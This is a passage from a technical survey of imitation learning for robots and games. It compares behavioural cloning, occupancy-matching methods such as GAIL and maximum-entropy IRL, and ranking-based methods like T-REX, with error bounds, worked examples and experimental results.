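If no policy in the class matches the expert exactly, the loss can depend on the horizon again. Learning is also slower when the expert acts at random, because the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. This penalty depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the return, so choosing at random between equally good actions does not add to it. The bound is more useful for showing how the loss scales with the length of a run than for predicting the loss of a large network, where it is too loose. With a million 32-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 22 million, and the bound does not rule out total failure until there are about 177 million recordings.

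The experiments mostly support it. Foster and colleagues cloned experts at controlling a simulated walking robot and playing the Atari game Beamrider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps and returns rescaled so that the expert always averaged about 1. As runs got longer, the clone's shortfall hardly changed for the robot and shrank slightly for Beamrider. It did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complicated policy. All the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert. This ensured that the expert's policy was in the policy class, which nobody can guarantee with human demonstrators.

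The walking-robot experiment also supports the practical case for cloning. Over one training run, the clone's log-loss on held-out recordings predicted its actual return well, so an engineer could choose between versions of a clone without running any of them.

### What knowing the dynamics adds

An earlier result by Rajaraman and colleagues seems to point the other way. They prove that for any learner, there is some task with $|S|$ states on which it loses at least on the order of $|S|H^2/N$ after seeing $N$ recordings. The bound holds even if the learner can query the expert during $N$ practice runs. The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at every step. Knowing what the expert does in a state at step 5 then reveals nothing about what it does there at step 6, and $\log|\Pi|$ is $H$ times larger than it would be with one rule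 for all steps.

For a deterministic expert, plain cloning achieves this rate, so in the worst case no method can beat it without further knowledge. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a single recording is enough to clone the expert perfectly in the three-state task that Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight. The task shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but not that a clone will have that error rate.

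Knowing the dynamics does help. Rajaraman and colleagues propose Mimic-MD, which copies the expert in every recorded state. In the other states, it uses the dynamics to choose actions that bring the policy's distribution over states close to the expert's. Its loss is at most on the order of $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or 10 for runs of 100 steps. A follow-up, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), shows that no method can improve on this dependence on $H$ in general. It also finds that knowing the expert is *optimal* removes the dependence on $H$ in three-state tasks with a reward only at the end.

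This supports cloning when the learner has only recordings, but supports the alternatives when it also has a simulator. Cloning uses neither the dynamics nor the assumption that the expert is close to optimal, whereas IRL typically uses both.

### Robots with continuous actions

Robots are a harder case because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces. A clone can reproduce "turn left" exactly, but it will almost never match a recorded force exactly, so it departs from the expert on every run. Foster and colleagues' bound then gives no useful guarantee.

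*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance, with an expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. It proves that in some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. In the proof, the learner can't tell from the recordings which of two systems it is in, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of a system of this kind, applying no force eventually did better than every learned policy.

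The result depends on the kind of policy, not on how it was learned, so it also covers IRL and offline reinforcement learning when they cannot interact with the environment. It is therefore not an argument for learning a reward from the same recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less with policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that build each action by gradually removing noise from random numbers (diffusion policies). Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states make even simple cloning safe from this error growth. The result also describes worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot has continuous actions too, yet its clone got no worse over longer runs.

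### Do clones only memorise?

A neural network trained by cloning can in principle fill the gaps between recordings, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Critics often say that cloning memorises pairs of states and actions, but that describes a lookup table better than a neural network. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* goes further and describes clones as learning a general mapping that can work on problems far larger than the demonstrator could practically handle.

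The best evidence for the critics comes from robots trained on few demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions. When they put the cup between those positions, the robot repeated one of the four nearest demonstrations almost exactly instead of blending them. It still performed a recorded movement when shown a picture of a cat or a dog. A lookup table, which found the most similar recorded image and replayed the actions that followed it, worked about as well on small datasets and took 0.34% of the computing time.

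He and colleagues attribute this to training large networks on little data, and think it may change as datasets grow. In a toy version, a large network trained on 20 points from a star-shaped outline reproduced those points, but with 100,000 points it learned the outline.

The variety of the data matters more than the amount. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that cloned policies did better on new objects and in new rooms as the number of training objects and rooms grew, roughly following a power law. Adding demonstrations with the same objects and rooms did not bring the same steady improvement. By extrapolation, the study predicts that a policy would need training data from 1,191 combinations of room and object to arrange a computer mouse almost perfectly in new settings, though each power law was fitted to only six data points. *Physical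 AI* (2026), a survey, accordingly advises engineers to attribute a clone's failures to factors such as data coverage rather than to supervised learning itself.

### Building extrapolation into a clone

Some recent policies look up recorded demonstrations when choosing an action, rather than relying on the network to generalise between them. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) presents a cloned policy that finds the recorded states nearest to the current one. It then predicts an action from the actions taken in those states and from how the current state differs from them. This policy performed 15 to 46% better than standard cloning on the same data.

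Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, use differences to reach goals outside the range of the demonstrations. Their policy receives camera images and a goal, such as the coordinates of a plate. It picks a recorded situation as an anchor and works out the difference between the current situation and that anchor. It then builds its actions step by step from random numbers. Every adjustment is a sum of products, each multiplying a feature of the anchor by a feature of the difference:

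$$v = f_1(\text{difference})\,g_1(\text{anchor}) + \cdots + f_r(\text{difference})\,g_r(\text{anchor}).$$

This form lets the policy handle new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose there is only one product, and a table has two differences as rows and two anchors as columns. If the top row is 2 and 6 and the bottom row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 9, because the second column is always three times the first. Now suppose the demonstrations in the grid have goals in columns 6 to 10. A goal in column 3 is new, but it is three columns from an anchor in column 6, and the demonstrations already contain goals three columns apart. The policy could not handle a goal in column 1, because it is at least five columns from every anchor and no two training goals are that far apart.

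Jung and colleagues prove that the error on unseen goals is at most a constant times the training error. The theorem assumes that the expert's behaviour has this product form with a small number of products, that the training data include differences like those at test time, and that the policy's representation of a situation keeps everything that affects the expert's choice. Even then the guarantee is weak, because the constant is at least 176 under the theorem's definitions.

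The policy did far better than that constant suggests. Across seven simulated settings, it reached unseen goals 79% of the time, compared with 30% for an ordinary clone that generates actions in the same way. On familiar goals the figures were 97% and 91%, so nearly all the gain came from extrapolation. The nearest-neighbour clone, which improved on standard cloning elsewhere, reached unseen goals only 28% of the time. On a real robot arm that placed mugs and inserted a pipette into unused holes of a rack, the new policy succeeded 50% of the time and the ordinary clone 18%, with one trained policy of each kind.

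Some of this ability comes from outside the demonstrations. When Jung and colleagues trained the image-processing network from scratch instead of using a pretrained one, success on unseen goals fell from 76% to 45%. A larger network raised the new policy's success from 59% to 69% but lowered the ordinary clone's from 30% to 20%, which suggests that the product structure matters more than network size.

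So a clone can cope with a moved goal without any reward, which it could never learn to do from the single recording in the grid. But the policy has seen demonstrations for many goals and must be told where the new one is, so it does not have to work out what the demonstrators wanted.

### Where the charge holds

The criticism that clones memorise still holds for states far from the data. On the real robot, failures became more common as the plate moved further from the demonstrated positions. A clone gives no warning when it reaches such states, as the robot's response to the cat shows. The lookup table of He and colleagues can raise an alarm when the current image is too far from every recorded one.

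This criticism also applies to tasks with many correct answers, even if the test questions resemble the training questions. Foster and colleagues' bound is useful when the expert's policy is on a fairly short list of candidates. As with the mathematics homework, this means the clone has to model habits that don't affect the mark. In a two-step task that Foster and colleagues construct, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second action can correct any first action. A clone needs many recordings to learn the pattern, while DAgger needs only a few runs to learn the correction.

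Joshi and colleagues show that maximising likelihood can guarantee little in such tasks. Given enough demonstrations, even the clone that settled on a false rule, and picked at random among the answers that rule allowed, is guaranteed some chance of answering correctly on nearly every question. That chance is at least one divided by the largest number of answers any rule allows. People can word essays or proofs in millions of ways, so for these the guaranteed chance is less than one in a million.

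## The case for matching how often states and actions occur

Advocates of occupancy matching want a policy that behaves like the demonstrators over whole runs, not only in each recorded state. They still use a reward to train the policy, but it need not be the reward the demonstrators had in mind or be useful after training. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why a learner whose goal is to act like the expert should use so much computation to infer a reward, which explains the expert's behaviour but doesn't directly specify which actions to take.

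### Matching features

An early version of the idea matches only a few summary quantities. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, with unknown weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. For a car, the features might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit another car. A policy's feature expectations $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the expected totals of each feature over a run, with later steps discounted. The return is then

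$$w_1\mu_1 + w_2\mu_2 + \cdots + w_k\mu_k,$$

so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, whatever the weights. If the two lists of expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy by repeating these steps:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
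2. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
3. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 1.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the demonstrator. The learner draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from all the policies found so far. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee doesn't depend on recovering the true weights.

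The guarantee is conservative about how much data is needed. With 15 features, it takes about 19,000 recordings to ensure, with 95% probability, a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible return. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each of five driving styles. For each style, they picked one of the resulting policies by inspection, and it visibly reproduced the style. Matching reproduces what the demonstrator did even when the behaviour is undesirable. One style was "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible, and the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the policy.

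The choice of features determines what counts as a match. If the only feature in the grid is being in the goal cell, all 48,620 shortest routes match the recording equally well, but if each cell has its own feature, only the recorded route matches. When the features leave out something important to the task, a policy can match them and still perform badly. Ho and Ermon tested two feature-matching methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and both did consistently worse than choosing actions at random.

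### Choosing among the matches

Many policies can match the same features, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random distribution over routes that still matches, so that the model adds no preferences of its own. If the dynamics involve no chance, each route $\zeta$ has probability

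$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp\bigl(\theta_1 f_1(\zeta) + \cdots + \theta_k f_k(\zeta)\bigr),$$

where $f_i(\zeta)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the route and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a route exponentially more likely.

To fit the weights, the learner compares the demonstrators' average feature totals with the totals its model predicts. If taxi drivers average five miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts three, training raises the weight on motorway miles. The method infers a reward, but training stops when all the predicted totals match the demonstrators'.

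Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 77.7% for the best rival IRL model and 72.4% for a planner that always picked the fastest route. These figures measure how closely each method matched the drivers' routes, so they don't show whether the drivers chose well.

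### Why inferring a reward leads to a match

Ho and Ermon dispensed with hand-picked features by allowing any reward on state-action pairs. Their version of IRL chooses the reward that solves

$$\min_r \Bigl[\max_\pi \bigl(H(\pi) + \text{return of } \pi\bigr) - \text{return of the demonstrator}\Bigr],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is a bonus for randomness. The bracket measures how far the best rival policy is ahead of the demonstrator, and IRL looks for the reward that makes this lead as small as possible.

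Both returns are sums over the occupancy measure, and the bonus also depends only on that measure. Writing $d$ for the rival's measure and $d_E$ for the demonstrator's, and dropping the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the problem becomes

$$\min_r \max_d \Bigl[H(d) + \sum_{s,a}\bigl(d(s,a)-d_E(s,a)\bigr)\,r(s,a)\Bigr].$$

The next step swaps the minimum and the maximum, which is valid because the expression is concave in $d$ and linear in $r$, and the achievable occupancy measures form a convex, closed and bounded set. After the swap, the inner problem minimises over $r$ for a fixed $d$. If $d$ differs from $d_E$ at some state-action pair, the expression can be made arbitrarily low with a huge reward there, negative if $d$ is larger than $d_E$ and positive if it is smaller. Only $d = d_E$ avoids this. Because $H$ is strictly concave, reinforcement learning on the inferred reward has only one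 solution, which is also $d_E$. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which restates the result, notes that this form of the argument needs an unrestricted class of rewards.

In this argument, the reward rises for state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the demonstrators do and falls for those it visits more often, until the frequencies match.

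Exact matching is a poor target when recordings are few, because the policy must then avoid every state-action pair missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore put a penalty on rewards, which replaces the requirement of equality with a distance between the two occupancy measures. The distance depends on the penalty. A penalty that restricts the reward to weighted sums of features gives Abbeel and Ng's method. GAIL uses another penalty and minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the two sets of behaviour apart.

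### How GAIL trains a policy

GAIL's classifier, usually called the discriminator, outputs a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, which changes only the signs and labels.) Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's.
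3. Give each of the policy's pairs a reward of $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. Change the policy slightly so that its expected return under this reward rises.

With equal amounts of data from each side, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d(s,a)}.$$

If the demonstrator visits a state-action pair four times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. If the ratio is reversed, $D$ is 0.2 and the reward is 0.22. These rewards change as the policy changes, so the discriminator has to be updated too.

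This corrects drift because the policy trains in the states it drifts into, and because the return includes all later rewards in the run. If the learner in the grid leaves the bottom row too early, $D$ and the reward stay close to 0 until it gets back to the recorded route, so reinforcement learning makes leaving early less likely and moves that lead back to the route more likely.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020) show in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that a clone's loss can grow with the square of the effective length of a run, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the loss from a given mismatch in occupancy grows only in proportion to that length. By the formula for the return, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the policy's occupancy is in the wrong place, the policy loses at most 1% of the largest possible return, however long the run.

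Xu and colleagues do not conclude that GAIL is better overall. A 1% mismatch in occupancy is harder to achieve than a 1% error rate on recorded states, because occupancy already includes the consequences of each mistake. Foster and colleagues also showed that a cloned policy's loss need not grow with the square of the run's length.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that cloning estimates the expert's policy, while the adversarial method it analyses searches over rewards and learns the dynamics before planning. The argument from simple rewards therefore applies to the adversarial method too, provided that it can practise enough to learn the dynamics.

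### The demonstrators' average as a ceiling

A policy that exactly matches the demonstrators' state-action occupancy has the same expected return as theirs under every reward on state-action pairs. Advocates can fairly call this a strength, since it holds even for standards that nobody thought to mention, but it also means the policy cannot outperform the demonstrators on average under any of those rewards.

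Suppose two people supply equal numbers of recordings from the bottom left corner of the grid. One always takes 18 steps, for a return of $0.9^{17} \approx 0.167$. The other always takes 30, for a return of $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. The combined recordings have the average of the two occupancy measures, so a policy that matches them has a return of

$$\tfrac12(0.167) + \tfrac12(0.047) = 0.107.$$

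A policy that matches the combined recordings of a good and a poor demonstrator performs better than the poor one but worse than the good one. More recordings in the same proportions would make the match more accurate without raising the level of performance being matched. The discriminator can't favour the better demonstrator, because both people's recordings carry the same label.

The ceiling applies to the matching policy, but a policy that maximises the inferred reward without the bonus for randomness can sometimes exceed it. Suppose the number of steps is the only feature, and recorded routes average 20 steps because the demonstrator wastes some moves. Ziebart and colleagues' model would also average 20, but the reward it infers would be a fixed penalty per step, and a policy that maximised this reward would take 18. The improvement here depends on someone having chosen step count as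 the feature, which already gives the learner a good deal of information about the task.

### What remains of the reward

GAIL may not produce even that much of a reward. When the match is perfect, $d$ equals $d_E$, so the best discriminator outputs one half for every pair the policy visits, and each of those pairs gets a reward of 0.69. In the grid, this constant would give a new policy trained on it no incentive to head for the goal instead of pushing against a wall. For pairs that neither the policy nor the demonstrators visit, the formula for $D$ gives 0 divided by 0, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

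For this reason *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as IRL. In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) likewise hold that no reward can be recovered from such methods, and they build on an adversarial form of IRL designed to produce a reward that transfers.

In practice, discriminators rarely give every input the same score, and the remaining differences may be useful. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulated table-top game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. They varied the distance between peg and ball and held everything else fixed. The discriminator always rated shorter distances as more expert-like, but its outputs ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. Sohm and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this kind of test to find useful terms for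 a hand-written reward.

In this case the discriminator was flat even though the policy matched the expert poorly. The policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board. It also moved at the maximum speed of 1 metre per second on almost every step, while the expert never exceeded 0.2 along either axis. As Sohm and colleagues acknowledge, the discriminator may have distinguished the two by speed alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that the narrow range of outputs caused the poor play.

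A constant reward can also affect behaviour if runs vary in length. At 0.69 per step, a policy gets more total reward by making the run last longer. If the reward were $\log D$ instead, each step would give −0.69, and the policy would get more by ending the run early. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, studied this in an experiment that trained more than 500,000 agents. In five of their ten tasks, runs end early when a robot falls or drops an object, so lasting longer usually means doing better. GAIL's positive reward did much better than $\log D$ on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared when they removed the incentive to prolong or shorten runs. They concluded that this incentive, rather than imitation, had accounted for much of the learning.

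### When matching beats cloning

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using recordings of experts they had trained with reinforcement learning. GAIL usually performed better, often by a wide margin when there were few recordings. Higher scores are better in all four tasks below.

| Task | Recordings | Clone | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
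| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid (walking robot) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,660 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

The incentive to make runs last longer may have helped GAIL on Hopper and Humanoid, where a fall ends the run. It can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where all runs have the same length. GAIL scored up to 8% above the expert, which was possible because it didn't match the expert exactly, but its training isn't designed to produce such gains. On Reacher, the clone needed fewer recordings than GAIL. With four recordings, GAIL did worse than random actions, which score −43.2, and adding a bonus for randomness raised its score only to −32.4.

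GAIL also needed far more practice than the table suggests. Four Hopper recordings contained about 200 state-action pairs, whereas GAIL's training used 25 million pairs from the simulator. Ho and Ermon found that the expert had needed a comparable amount of practice to learn from the true reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that so much trial and error can be risky on a physical system.

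Ho and Ermon's recordings were unusual in holding only scattered steps from each run, and *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that these gaps explain why cloning did so badly. In the grid, a clone trained on every third action of the 18 would have to guess in 12 of the cells on the route, while a clone trained on the complete recording would not have to guess in any. A learner that can practise could fill the gaps by discovering which moves connect the recorded cells.

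Li and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots, using one complete recording per task. In 2019, *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* had introduced ValueDICE, an occupancy-matching method that can work offline, and reported that cloning usually failed with one recording but caught up with ValueDICE when given ten. Li and colleagues found that cloning had failed because it overfitted. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, it nearly matched the expert from one recording, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE had a comparable penalty built in and did poorly without it.

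The result makes sense because these simulators have almost no randomness and start every run in nearly the same position, so a clone that accurately copies a complete run has little opportunity to drift. Replayed actions worked for Gavenski and Rodrigues in MountainCar for the same reason. Such tasks are a weak test of how well a method recovers from drift.

Li and colleagues also proved that, in a simple setting with finitely many states, the clone is the best possible match when the learner has one complete recording and no practice. They measured the match by the total absolute difference between occupancy measures. Without practice or known dynamics, the learner has no information about how to return from unrecorded states, so matching loses its main advantage over cloning.

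More recent comparisons still show large gaps. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the adversarial method DAIL had mean returns between 0.88 and 1.72 on four robot tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.23 for a clone. IQ-Learn, a non-adversarial alternative, scored no higher than the clone on any of the four tasks. Given Li and colleagues' findings, the size of such gaps may depend heavily on how complete the recordings are and how carefully the clone is trained.

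The table-top game studied by Sohm and colleagues is a harder test because an opponent keeps pushing play into new states. They trained clones on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of expert play. With more data, the clones got better at predicting the expert's actions on new data, but at every dataset size they stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert. This fits the advocates' claim that cloning's problem is drift rather than a shortage of data, and the warning in *Physical AI* that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in use. But Sohm and colleagues tried only one small network and did not isolate the opponent's effect. GAIL did little better than cloning. When each policy played against itself, GAIL scored 0.116 goals per episode and a clone of human players scored 0.102, but GAIL also steered its own peg into the goal more often.

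Most of these demonstrations came from programs, and Orsini and colleagues found that results on such demonstrations are a poor guide to results on human ones. The reward formula that worked best on program-generated demonstrations was not the best on human demonstrations. They also found that starting from a cloned policy helped only slightly, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning significantly. The discriminator started untrained, and its early rewards were so poor that the policy soon lost much of what it had learned from cloning.

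With much more human data, the two methods have worked well together. In the simulated playroom of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, agents trained with both methods and auxiliary objectives outperformed agents trained by cloning alone. The tests included ratings by people who watched the agents or interacted with them.

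## The case that extra information lets a learner surpass its demonstrators

A policy that matches both a good and a poor demonstrator ends up between them, because the recordings don't show which of the two was better. People often know which was better, or know something nearly as useful, such as that collisions are bad. Advocates of using this knowledge argue that supplying it takes much less work than writing a reward by hand and can let a policy outperform even the best recorded demonstration.

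### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, keep Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. They also assume somebody has defined the features so that more of each is never worse. In their driving simulator, the speed feature rises with the car's speed, and the collision feature is 0.5 normally and 0 while the car is touching another. The learner isn't given the weights, only the constraints that none is negative and that they add up to 1.

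Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the policy look worst next to the demonstrator. If the policy has feature expectations $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ and the demonstrator has $\mu^E_1, \dots, \mu^E_k$, the largest gain that the learner can guarantee is

$$v^* = \max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{w}\;\bigl[w_1(\mu_1-\mu^E_1) + \cdots + w_k(\mu_k-\mu^E_k)\bigr].$$

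Suppose there are two features. The demonstrator's expectations are 0.5 and 0.4, and an available policy has 0.7 and 0.5. If the first weight is $w$, the policy's gain is

$$0.2w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.1w,$$

which is at least 0.1 whatever $w$ is. The learner still has no idea how much each feature matters, but it doesn't need to know, because the policy is better on both.

A policy that is worse on one feature can still be useful as part of a mixture. Suppose a second policy has expectations of 0.4 and 0.8. On its own, it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it loses 0.1 if only the first feature matters. But a learner that follows the first policy in five out of six runs and the second in the other gains 0.15 on each feature, and so at least 0.15 overall.

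The guaranteed gain is never negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the learner could respond with the best policy for those weights, which would do at least as well as the demonstrator. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the guaranteed gain is the same whichever player moves first.

The gain depends entirely on knowing the signs. If more of the first feature might be bad, the opponent could put all the weight on having less of it, and the policy with 0.7 would be 0.2 worse than the demonstrator. When the learner knows none of the signs, any departure from the demonstrator's feature expectations is a loss under some possible reward. The most the learner can guarantee is then to match the demonstrator, as Abbeel and Ng's method does.

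Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and trains a policy that is optimal for those weights. It then moves weight towards the features on which this policy compares worst with the demonstrator, trains another policy, and repeats. The result is an equal mixture of all these policies. Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm on a three-lane road with two simulated drivers, one who drove fast and didn't care about collisions, and one who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

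| Driver or method | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

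The fast demonstrator already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could improve on those two features, and the guaranteed gain was zero. The learned policy still halved the collisions. It couldn't slow down to avoid the rest without risking doing worse than the demonstrator, because the true reward might depend on speed alone.

With the bad demonstrator, the learned policy had the same results as one trained with no demonstrations, so the good driving came from the signs. Similarly, if the number of steps is the only feature in the grid and the learner knows that fewer steps are better, it already knows the whole reward and demonstrations add no information.

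### Beating every demonstration instead of the average

Syed and Schapire's guarantee is relative to the demonstrators' average, which is a low standard if some demonstrations are very poor. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim to beat each demonstration separately and on every feature at once. They describe behaviour by its costs, so that less of each feature is better. Beating every demonstration on every cost is often impossible, so they measure how far a run falls short of doing so. They call this quantity subdominance. For a run with costs $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and a demonstration with costs $\tilde f_1, \dots, \tilde f_k$, one version of it is

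$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\bigl(0,\;\alpha_i(f_i-\tilde f_i)+1\bigr).$$

A cost adds nothing to the sum once the run beats the demonstration by a margin of $1/\alpha_i$.

Suppose the demonstrations in the grid are the indirect walks of 24 and 30 steps, the only cost is the number of steps, and the margin is six steps. A 24-step route has a subdominance of 1 against the 24-step walk and 0 against the 30-step walk, because it is six steps shorter than the latter. As the route gets shorter still, only the 24-step walk affects training, and subdominance reaches zero at 18 steps. A method that matched the demonstrations' average would have a target of 27 steps.

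Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target, with 300 tasks per person. The costs were based on the cursor's distance from the target, speed and acceleration. The learned movements beat 78% of the test recordings on every cost at once, compared with 50% for maximum entropy IRL. Removing the slowest recordings from the training data raised the figure for maximum entropy IRL to 72%.

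*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) connects subdominance with the theory that people often settle for acceptable behaviour instead of looking for the best. A novice at a lunar-lander game, for example, may be content with any landing that avoids a crash, however slow or jerky. If a demonstrator finds their own run acceptable and judges runs by some non-negative weighting of the listed costs, they must also accept any run with zero subdominance against it, because that run is at least as good on every cost. This holds even if the weights and standards change from one demonstration to the next. The paper therefore uses subdominance as the training signal instead of fitting a reward.

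The main version of the method had a higher average return than held-out demonstrations in five simulated tasks. It beat the best recorded run in only two, scoring 198 against 194 for balancing a pole and 1,591 against 1,483 for a running robot. With recordings of people playing the lunar-lander game, the policy averaged 193, compared with 173 for the people, whose best run scored 303. Four other versions of the method scored 6 or less on the human data, so this success may depend on details of the training.

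The guarantee covers only the costs on the list. If a demonstrator also cares about fuel and nobody has listed it, a landing can be better on every listed cost and still be unacceptable.

### Learning from a ranking

In a video game, where the learner sees only pixels, ranking recordings of play is easier than listing the right features. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) learns a reward from such a ranking. Brown and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots and the eight Atari games. Most IRL methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, but T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, and all of them may be poor under that reward.

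A neural network gives each state a score, and the predicted return $\hat R$ of a recording is the sum of its scores. If recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$, the training loss for that pair is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\hat R_j)}{\exp(\hat R_i)+\exp(\hat R_j)}.$$

The fraction is the predicted probability that $j$ is better, and it has the same form as in reward models trained on preference pairs. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, which is a problem for ordinary IRL. In T-REX, that reward gives every comparison a probability of one half, so training moves away from it.

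Suppose someone ranks the 24-step walk above the 30-step one. A reward of −0.5 per step gives them returns of −12 and −15, and the predicted probability that the shorter walk is better is 95%. The same reward gives an 18-step route that nobody demonstrated a return of −9, correctly placing it above both walks. But a reward of 3 for passing through some cell that only the 24-step walk crosses explains the ranking equally well. A policy trained on that reward would head for the cell and might never reach the goal.

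Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) find in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, each randomly chosen comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons leave fewer than 1%. Comparisons among a few recordings are less informative because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the learner already knows that A beats C. Twelve recordings make 66 pairs, but there are only about 479 million ways to rank them, so a full ranking contains at most as much information as 29 independent yes-or-no answers.

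### How T-REX trains on clips

A network trained on only 66 pairs of long recordings can overfit. T-REX therefore cuts short clips from the recordings and labels each pair of clips by the ranking of the recordings they came from. For seven of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, with clips of 50 to 100 observations. Some labels are wrong, because a higher-ranked recording can contain worse clips, but using many pairs offsets some of this noise. In the eighth game, the racing game Enduro, training on short clips didn't produce a policy that could score, so Brown and colleagues used nearly complete recordings with most of the frames left out. They also hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them.

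Brown and colleagues choose the clips so that the one from the better run never starts earlier in the game than the one from the worse run. They found that this improved performance, and they give two likely reasons. It avoids comparing the end of a poor run with the beginning of a good one, and it encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the highest-scoring screen they found had many bricks missing.

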